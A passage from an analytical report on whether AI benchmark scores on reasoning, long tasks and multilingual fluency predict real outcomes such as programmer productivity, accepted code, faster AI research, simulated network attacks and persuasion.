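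Faulty translation can distort other tests much more. For *GAIA-v2-LILT*, Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker (2026) had linguists correct machine-translated versions of GAIA, an earlier agent benchmark, in Arabic, German, Hindi, Korean and Portuguese. In one Arabic task, the translation software had turned the expected answer, "CUB" (the Olympic code for Cuba), into the word for a lion cub. After the corrections, scores rose by 10.9 to 32.7 points. Averaged over three leading models and the five languages, the gap with English shrank from about 34 points to 13, so roughly 60% of the original gap came from the test.

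The remaining gap ranged from 3.1 points for GPT-5.4 in German to 30.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 in Arabic. Opus led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 5.5 points in English but trailed it by an average of 2.5 in the other five languages. With 165 tasks per language, Gemini's 2.5-point lead could be due to chance. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that the best agent in English is also the best in Hindi.

### Larger models and more reasoning

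Making a model larger did not close the gap. Caciolai and colleagues tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 with one attempt per task. From the weakest model to the strongest, the gaps between English and the other languages were 8.1, 7.5, 10.4 and 12.7 points. The researchers conclude that the gap widens with scale, but the weakest model scored only 17.8% in English, which limited how large its gap could be. The models' scores in the other languages were 55%, 62%, 62% and 60% of their English scores, so the relative gap changed little among the three stronger models.

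More reasoning did not remove the gap either. When the researchers ran Opus 4.7 in Italian, Japanese and Turkish at two high levels of reasoning, the average gap with English was 9.2 points at the lower level and 7.8 at the higher. The extra reasoning removed most of the loss on tasks that required adapting to changes, but much less of the loss on carrying out instructions.

### Why models reason in English

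*Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) reports that models often reason in a different language from the one the question was asked in, most often English. According to the paper, one cause is that models learn to reason mainly from English examples and then have to carry that ability over to other languages. Collections of long worked solutions in other languages have been small, often a few thousand examples or fewer.

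Reinforcement learning can strengthen a model's tendency to reason in English. If the reward depends only on the right answer, and the model reaches it more often in English, training makes English reasoning more likely. Developers can counter this by also rewarding the model for keeping to one language, as DeepSeek did.

The preference may also extend beyond the visible text. *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (2026) cites several studies that found an English-centred structure in the internal calculations of models working in other languages.

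When a model reasons in English but answers in another language, some users cannot check its reasoning. For example, a Swahili speaker who does not read English can read the answer but not the reasoning behind it.

### Reasoning in the language of the question

Earlier experiments suggested that models reason much worse in other languages than in English. One found a gap of about 19 points on competition mathematics, averaged over nine languages. But those experiments used little training data in the other languages, which may explain the gap. Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026), in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, repeated the comparison with far more data, machine-translating about 500,000 worked examples from English into French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Swahili.

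For each of these five languages, the researchers trained two copies of the same 8-billion-parameter model on about 10 billion tokens each. Both copies were trained on questions and answers in that language, but one was trained on reasoning in the same language and the other on reasoning in English, an approach known as English-pivoted reasoning. The researchers also trained an English-only copy. The table gives average scores in each language on five tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming. The middle column shows the result of an operation called a layer swap.

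| Language of the test | Reasons in that language | Same, with English middle layers | Reasons in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 72.4 | 74.7 | 75.0 |
| German | 72.6 | 75.2 | 75.7 |
| Spanish | 72.4 | 74.8 | 74.3 |
| Chinese | 70.8 | 71.6 | 73.9 |
| Swahili | 67.0 | 69.1 | 70.5 |

Reasoning in English still gave higher scores, but only by 1.9 to 3.5 points. The gap was larger on competition mathematics, at 5 to 8 points in the four major languages and 12 in Swahili. The researchers regard these gaps as upper limits, because machine translation errors mainly hurt the copies that reasoned in other languages.

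Lasbordes and colleagues compared how training had changed each copy of the model to see where reasoning takes place. In each of the model's 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35, they treated the changes to the parameters as a direction and measured how closely the directions agreed across the six copies. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated directions. The average cosine was low in the first and last layers but about 0.6 in layers 13 to 22. In those middle layers, a single shared direction accounted for 65% to 74% of the variation, compared with about 17% for six unrelated changes of equal size. Training had changed the middle layers in much the same way in every language, while the changes near the input and output depended on the language.

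The similarity could partly reflect shared training examples, since all the copies learned from versions of the same English collection. The layer swap is a stronger test because it measures the effect of changing the model. The researchers replaced layers 13 to 22 of the French copy with those of the English copy, without further training. The new model still reasoned in French, and its score rose from 72.4 to 74.7, closing 89% of the gap with English reasoning. The same swap closed 83% of the gap in German and 60% in Swahili, and in Spanish the new model scored slightly higher than the English-reasoning copy. In Chinese, swapping all ten layers made about 60% of the reasoning switch back to English. A narrower swap prevented this but closed only 27% of the gap.

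These results support the idea that a reasoning core works for several languages, but that training in some languages develops it better than training in others. When the researchers put German or Chinese middle layers into the French copy, the improvement disappeared. They also chose the range of layers partly by its scores on the French tests, so the French figure may be somewhat too high. A smaller trial in French with another model gave consistent results, but the same layers may not do the same job in models hundreds of times larger.

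### Understanding the question

If reasoning works much the same way in different languages, the largest losses in low-resource languages probably arise before reasoning begins. Kang, Hwang and colleagues tested this in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) by splitting the task into understanding the question, reasoning, and writing the answer. They removed errors of understanding by placing a correct English translation of the question at the start of the model's reasoning, and errors of writing by taking the answer from the reasoning instead of the final reply.

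Supplying a translation raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, on easy Swahili mathematics problems from 29.3% to 88.0%. Taking the answer from the model's reasoning raised it only to 31.7%. Without a translation, the model wrote that one Swahili problem was confusing, then left out a rotten orange mentioned in the question and got the sum wrong. On the hardest problems, the translation raised Swahili accuracy from 28.8% to 50.4%, close to the model's 53.9% in English.

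Across ten languages and five models, how well a model translated a language into English also correlated at 0.95 with how well it reasoned in that language. The amount of training text in each language could produce that correlation by itself, so the experiment with supplied translations is better evidence.

Leading models seem to have largely overcome this problem on short questions. For *DeepSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), professional translators translated grade-school mathematics problems and other tests into Southeast Asian languages. The table compares mathematics scores in English with the average for eight low-resource languages, including Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Ilocano. It also gives an automatic measure of errors when models translate from English into these languages.

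| Model | Mathematics in English (%) | Mathematics in low-resource languages (%) | Translation errors (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2 | 96.4 | 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8 | 95.4 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.4 | 92.8 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.0 | 83.6 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.6 | 38.8 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.2 | 36.2 | 17.6 |

The models that translated badly also lost most of their accuracy on translated mathematics problems. *PluraMath* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with scores varying much less across languages for larger proprietary models such as GPT-5.4 than for small ones. Translated mathematics tests therefore mostly measure mathematical ability in models that can read the questions, but they also measure reading ability in weaker models. The low-resource scores separate the leaders from the two smallest models far more clearly than the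 English scores do, partly because the smallest models are older, dating from 2024. The three leaders' scores differ by less than four points, too little to rank them with confidence.

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B to call a translator only when it needed one. For each training question, the model produced four answers from the original text and four with an English translation. Translation counted as helpful for a question if it led to at least two more right answers.

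During reinforcement learning, the model then received 1 point for a right answer, or 1.1 if it had called the translator on a question where translation helped, or 0.9 if it had called it unnecessarily. It received nothing for a wrong answer.

Average accuracy over four sets of questions in ten languages rose from 44.9% to 54.4%, and the model called the translator on about 20% of the questions. Ordinary reinforcement learning without a translator reached 46.0%. Translating every question reached 55.4%, at more than twice the cost per question. The training covered only Arabic, Thai and Swahili, but on easy mathematics accuracy rose from 8.0% to 87.2% in Zulu and from 8.5% to 56.3% in Yoruba. In Telugu it rose only from 66.7% to 68.0%, although translating every question would have raised it to 81.9%, so the model still missed some gaps in its understanding.

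Without such training, a misunderstanding is hard for the user to see. Kang and Kim found that when models misread a question, their reasoning often expressed doubt, but their final answers sounded confident.

### Fluency as a gate or as a separate skill

These experiments suggest that reasoning is a separate skill from fluency, but that a model needs fluency in a language to reason well on questions in it. Another program's translation restored most of Qwen3-4B's mathematics. Translation adds no mathematical ability, so reasoning cannot simply be part of fluency. But performance still depended on the language of the questions. With the same parameters each time, the English-only copy trained by Lasbordes and colleagues averaged 77.0% on tests in English, 74.3% in French, 66.5% in Chinese and 38.0% in Swahili.

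The gate explains results on short questions better than results on long tasks. Opus 4.7's success on search tasks fell from 95.6% in English to 78.0% in German, which leading models read and write very well. One possible reason is that a long task makes the agent pass through the gate many times, as it reads a request, then emails, then search results. An extra 1% chance of a fatal misreading at each of 12 steps would cut success by about 11%, which is also Opus's proportional loss across the ten languages. Agents may also get less practice at acting in languages other than English. Kim and colleagues warn that the shortage of agent benchmarks in other languages reinforces a bias towards English in training. An agent might therefore fully understand German and still be less skilled at acting on it.

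An experiment like the one by Kang and colleagues could help separate these explanations. If an agent had a correct English translation beside every German email and calendar entry, errors of understanding should disappear, and any remaining loss would point to a lack of practice. For now, premise 4, that reasoning and long-task scores measure something distinct from fluency, has better support for reasoning than for long tasks, because supplying a translation has shown that models already had the mathematical skill, but the agent studies include no equivalent test.

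## What each kind of score predicts

Premise 5 is that scores on reasoning and long tasks predict the effects that lead governments and laboratories to single out frontier models, including useful work, faster AI research and help with cyberattacks. A score can predict results on other tests very well but predict real work poorly, because tests share features that real work often lacks, such as complete instructions and an answer that a program can check.

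### Predicting time horizons from other benchmarks

Epoch AI's general score is a good guide to a model's time horizon, METR's measure of how long a task it can complete. For *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind calculated general scores for 179 models from 1,324 results on 38 benchmarks. They took the models that METR had also tested and used about 60% of them to fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the horizon. They kept the rest to check the line, and report an R² of 0.85, meaning that the score accounted for 85% of the variation in log horizons. The line is

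horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

where C is a model's capability on the paper's own scale, which Epoch AI later rescaled to make the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). An increase of 0.19 in C doubles the predicted horizon. The table compares the formula's predictions with METR's measurements, in minutes.

| Model | C | Predicted horizon | METR, original tasks | METR, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
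| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 | 138 | 214 |

Every prediction is within a factor of about 1.6 of METR's figures. Some of these models were probably used to fit the line, so this is not an independent test. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI said was not at the frontier, has a C of 2.09, which gives a prediction of 23 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of about 30.

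Single benchmarks did worse. Twenty of the 38 shared too few models with METR's data, and the median R² for the other 18 was 0.62. GPQA Diamond, the science exam, reached 0.75. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models, and a high R² is much easier to get with so few. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², so guessing the average horizon for every model would have been more accurate. This is surprising because METR's tasks, like SWE-bench Verified's, are mostly programming. Specialisation may partly explain it, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than expected from its general score, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower.

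The general score is much less useful for comparing leading models. The top ten in the paper were within about 0.2 of each other on C, which corresponds to a factor of two in horizon, and the formula's errors are nearly that large. Part of the high R² comes from comparing old models with new ones. Comparing horizons with the current ECI would also be partly circular because METR's horizons are now included in it.

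Nobody can check predicted time horizons above the ceiling of METR's measurements. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (forecastingaifutures) converts the jump in ECI between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, which would raise it from 12 hours to 87. METR could establish only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours.

### Predicting success on an unfamiliar question

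An average score does not show which questions a model will get right. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to predict this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, using a method called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). They had a language model rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven of the scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal expression, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it bundles together. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it gets half the questions right.

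Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the question demands level 4 on the second scale, where the model reaches only 2. An average of the four abilities would hide this gap.

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models, using the ratings and that model's past results. They measured the predictors' quality with AUROC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The predictors averaged 0.84 on familiar kinds of question, 0.81 on tasks left out of the training data, and 0.75 on whole benchmarks left out. A rival predictor, a language model trained on the text of the questions, matched ADeLe on familiar questions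 but scored 0.79 on new tasks.

Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o will answer a question correctly. The 2025 preprint also gives 0.88 for GPT-4o, but as an AUROC on familiar questions, and it drops to 0.85 on new tasks. High accuracy is easier to reach than a high AUROC here because GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so a predictor that always forecast success would be 71% accurate.

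The method was weakest on unfamiliar benchmarks, which matter most for premise 5. AUROC fell there by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to training questions that cover too few combinations of demands, and add that there were too few very hard questions to show where a strong model fails. None of the 15 models is more advanced than OpenAI's o1, and few of the benchmarks involve agents. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), *Nature* published the study in April 2026, by which time much stronger models were available.

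ADeLe also shows that the 20 common benchmarks generally place low demands on verbal expression. A forecast based on their questions is therefore much more informative about whether a model will solve a logic problem than about whether it will write a good letter.

### Experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a randomised trial METR ran to find out whether AI made skilled programmers faster. Sixteen developers listed real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When allowed, most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers took 19% longer with AI, with an uncertainty range of 2% to 39%.

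The developers had expected AI to speed them up by 24%, and afterwards they still wrongly believed it had sped them up by 20%, according to Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?*. Surveys in which people estimate their own gains are therefore weak evidence of a model's value.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include zero change.

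METR considers these results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of surveyed developers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. For example, if AI halves the time on four of a developer's ten equally long tasks and does not affect the other six, the true saving is 20%. If the developer withholds two of those four, the measured saving falls to 12.5%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took.

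The change between the trials is consistent with the rise in benchmark scores. The longest time horizons METR measured rose from about an hour at the start of 2025 to about five hours by the end, while the returning developers went from 19% slower with AI to 18% faster. But the developers' habits, tools and choice of tasks also changed. Both trials compared work with and without AI, not with stronger and weaker models, so neither measured how much a higher score speeds up work.

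### Code that people would accept

AI can score well and still help little, partly because automatic tests check only part of what a programmer has to deliver. METR (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two projects in the original trial. Its code passed the tests on 38% of attempts. METR's staff read 15 submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to use. Most lacked adequate tests or documentation, or ignored the project's formatting rules. The staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four passing submissions, on tasks that took the original programmers an average of 1.3 hours.

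For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. They reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified without being told who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68%. METR divided each model's approval rate by this human rate, so a model with 34% of its solutions approved would score 50%. On that scale, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 points lower than the automatic ones. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half the solutions that passed the automatic tests.

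The benchmark is still of some use for ranking models, but the gap between its automatic score and maintainers' approval can hide differences between them. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, many solutions went from failing the tests to passing them with poor code quality, so the automatic score rose while the approval rate hardly changed. GPT-5's code quality was also much worse than that of Anthropic's models, which an automatic test would not show.

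METR does not conclude that the models can't write acceptable code, because each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer normally revises a solution after review. METR also expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025. By May 2026, Claude was succeeding on 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. Progress has therefore extended beyond clearly specified problems, although Anthropic chose the tasks and reported the results.

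### Paid work and finished products

Some benchmarks use work that people are paid to do. In OpenAI's GDPval, experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, on tasks from 44 occupations, such as legal briefs and engineering designs. When it came out in September 2025, they rated the best model's work as good as or better than the expert's in just under half of comparisons. A month later, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as design, video and architecture. The best agent finished 2.5% of them to a standard that a client would accept.

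Those figures are more than a year old and are a poor guide to what agents can do now, but they show how much the choice of work matters. Leading models of the same generation did almost as well as professionals on GDPval but failed nearly all of the freelance projects. GDPval tasks are clearly described and come with files and instructions, whereas a freelance project often needs many files in unusual formats that fit together. A reasoning score alone could not have predicted both results. METR suspects that its warning about SWE-bench also applies to GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval in which a language model, rather than a professional, compares the work.

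Data from ordinary software companies show that gains in writing code shrink before they reach a finished product. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports on a study by researchers at MIT and the Wharton School of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Agents that write code alongside a developer raised the number of lines by 741% and proposed changes by 65%, but software releases by only 20%.

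Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard found a similar pattern in records from more than 700 companies up to March 2026, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. After a company introduced agents, its programmers wrote 30% more lines of code and proposed 23% more changes, but the rate at which they completed planned tasks did not change significantly. Proposed changes took 49% longer to be accepted, and reviewers asked for corrections almost twice as often. Lines of code rose much less than in the GitHub study, perhaps because these figures average over whole companies, including people who seldom use the tools.

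Arithmetic explains much of this. If writing code takes 30% of the time needed to make a product and AI makes that part five times faster, the work takes 0.7 + 0.3/5 = 0.76 of the original time, so the product is finished only about 1.3 times as fast. Even if the code were written instantly, it would be finished only 1.4 times as fast. A coding benchmark measures the part that AI speeds up, so it will overstate the effect on the whole until agents can also do the reviewing, testing and planning. In the Harvard data, AI agents were writing 23% of review comments by March 2026, so people were still doing most of the reviewing.

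These studies are better evidence about whether AI helps than about whether benchmark scores predict how much it helps, because none of them sorted the companies or developers by the capability of the model they used.

### AI research at Anthropic

Laboratories watch for the automation of AI research more closely than for most other effects, because it could speed up progress in everything else. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR worked with the company's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 of its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

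The main published evidence is Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's finding that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's own figure, in the document it published with Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. METR's is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. Public benchmark scores can therefore miss part of an acceleration inside a laboratory.

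METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI but considers that number very uncertain. If the pace doubled and 80% of the increase came from AI, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. Staff told METR that AI mainly assists people and does not yet make major contributions alone, but they saw signs that this would change soon.

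Other measures gave much larger numbers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, employees using Anthropic's strongest internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day as in earlier years, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a METR note, Kwa (2026) argued that coding agents must still have more than doubled researchers' output if a line of code is worth as much as before. Others at METR disagreed with the note's assumptions and conclusion.

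METR's finding supports premise 5, that high scores predict faster AI research, less directly than it seems to. METR's main published measure of faster research is a faster rise in scores, so if those scores overstate progress, so does the estimate of acceleration. METR itself warns that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. It adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast, and that further automation could make its estimate too low.

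Evidence that did not depend on the index would help, but Anthropic removed most of it from the public version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing exactly what drives the speedup could help other developers go faster. Readers must therefore rely on METR's judgement of data they cannot see. That judgement is still some evidence, because METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi.

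Direct tests of research skill also have limits as predictors. One of Anthropic's internal tests measures how much a model can speed up training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The result grew 17-fold in a year when the company's overall progress roughly doubled in speed, so the test is sensitive to differences between models but exaggerates their effect on overall progress. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic still believed in August that AI had not doubled the speed of its research, but it had become less sure because its most concrete tests of research tasks were starting to saturate. A saturated test could no longer give warning of the acceleration that METR found in October.

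### Attacks on computer networks

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, reported results from its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network. The institute had strengthened the network's security and had not deliberately planted any way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the whole network without human help in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to beat a much smaller and less well-defended network.

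The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. The institute still says the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk.

General scores rose along with success, but the size of the rise depended on the test. Between GPT-5.6 Sol, which always failed, and GPT-6 Astra, which always succeeded, scores on GPQA Diamond and LifeSciBench rose by less than two points. The score on Terminal-Bench Science almost tripled, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 and on the version of ExploitBench with recent software flaws rose at least sevenfold. A regulator watching saturated science exams would have missed the change, but would have seen a large jump on tests of long tasks, new games or hacking.

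Even a good general score would not have predicted when models would start to succeed. An attack with many steps can go from almost impossible to likely after a modest gain in reliability. On a 32-step attack, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time and cannot repair mistakes will finish only 3% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish 72% of the time. A regulator who wants to know whether a model can complete such an attack therefore needs to test it on the attack itself, while a general score is more useful for deciding which models to test.

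This case is good evidence for premise 5, though all the evidence comes from simulations. The models that differed in agentic and reasoning scores also differed in a dangerous ability, and no fluency test would have separated them nearly as much.

### Persuasion

Fluency is more plausible as a marker of persuasion than of any other dangerous ability. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations make this stronger evidence than OpenAI's tests of GPT-4.5, in which GPT-4.5 tried to persuade another model.

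The debaters and canvassers were fluent too, so fluency alone cannot explain why AI beat them. A model might have an advantage because it knows more facts, never tires, or adapts its argument to each listener. These advantages probably depend on fluency, since few people give money in response to a message they can hardly follow. But every leading model is fluent, so fluency cannot distinguish one from another.

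Reasoning is not an obvious explanation either. GPT-4.5 led OpenAI's persuasion tests but trailed the company's reasoning models elsewhere, and its habit of asking for small sums was a matter of strategy, not style. However, Zhou and colleagues found that reasoning models did better on questions about what other people think and want, a skill that should help with persuasion. They had only about 300 such questions and advise caution.

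An experiment could separate the effects of argument strength and fluency on persuasion. Researchers could give people the same arguments in polished and clumsy prose, then strong and weak arguments in equally polished prose. If prose quality made most of the difference, fluency would predict persuasion. They could also test many models to see whether persuasiveness follows general capability scores or user ratings more closely. Until someone does this, persuasion remains a gap in premise 5. Neither reasoning scores nor fluency scores are known to predict it, so a regulator concerned about persuasion would need to test for it directly.

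### Who can use a model

Multilingual skill predicts how much of a model's ability is available to people who do not speak English. Models perform worse in other major languages than in English, but the drop is usually smaller than the differences between models. In Caciolai and colleagues' agent test, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 73.6% in ten other languages, while GPT-5.4 scored 68.4% in English, so the general ranking was still a good guide to which model to choose.

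Fluency can matter more than anything else in low-resource languages. On translated grade-school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B lost more than half of its English score on average in Lao, Khmer and similar languages, while the leading models lost less than four points. Much of the smaller model's mathematical ability is therefore of little use to someone who speaks only Lao, and an English benchmark does not show this loss.

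Language ability can also decide the choice between strong models. Kimi K2 did well in round-trip translation through major languages but lost the meaning of almost every text in the chain that included Quechua and Guarani, where Gemini-3-Flash did far better. Such tests predict whether speakers of a language will get usable answers, but not how many people will use a model, which also depends on its price, internet access and whether people have heard of it.

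Good multilingual scores therefore predict an important outcome that reasoning scores miss, but not one of those in premise 5. A government should care a great deal about multilingual scores when choosing a model for a public health service in several languages, but it has less reason to when deciding which laboratories to inspect for dangerous capabilities.

### Markers and outcomes compared

| Marker | Outcome | Strength of evidence | Main doubt |
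|---|---|---|---|
| General capability score | Time horizon | Strong across generations of models | Errors are about as large as the gaps between leading models |
| ADeLe ability profile | Success on an unfamiliar question | Good on new tasks, moderate on new benchmarks | Older models and few agent tasks |
| Time horizon | Time saved by experienced programmers | Weak | No trial compared stronger and weaker models |
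| Automatic programming tests | Code that maintainers accept | Moderate | About half of passing solutions were not acceptable |
| Coding and reasoning scores | Finished products and paid projects | Weak | Review and planning limit the gains, and results depend heavily on the kind of work |
| General capability score | Pace of AI research | Moderate | The score is also the main published measure of the outcome |
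| Agent, hacking and new reasoning tests | Long attacks on simulated networks | Moderate for ranking models, weak for timing | No active defenders, and few models tested |
| Language fluency | Persuasion | Weak | The human experts were fluent too |
| Multilingual fluency | Usable answers for speakers of other languages | Strong in low-resource languages | Little evidence about actual use |
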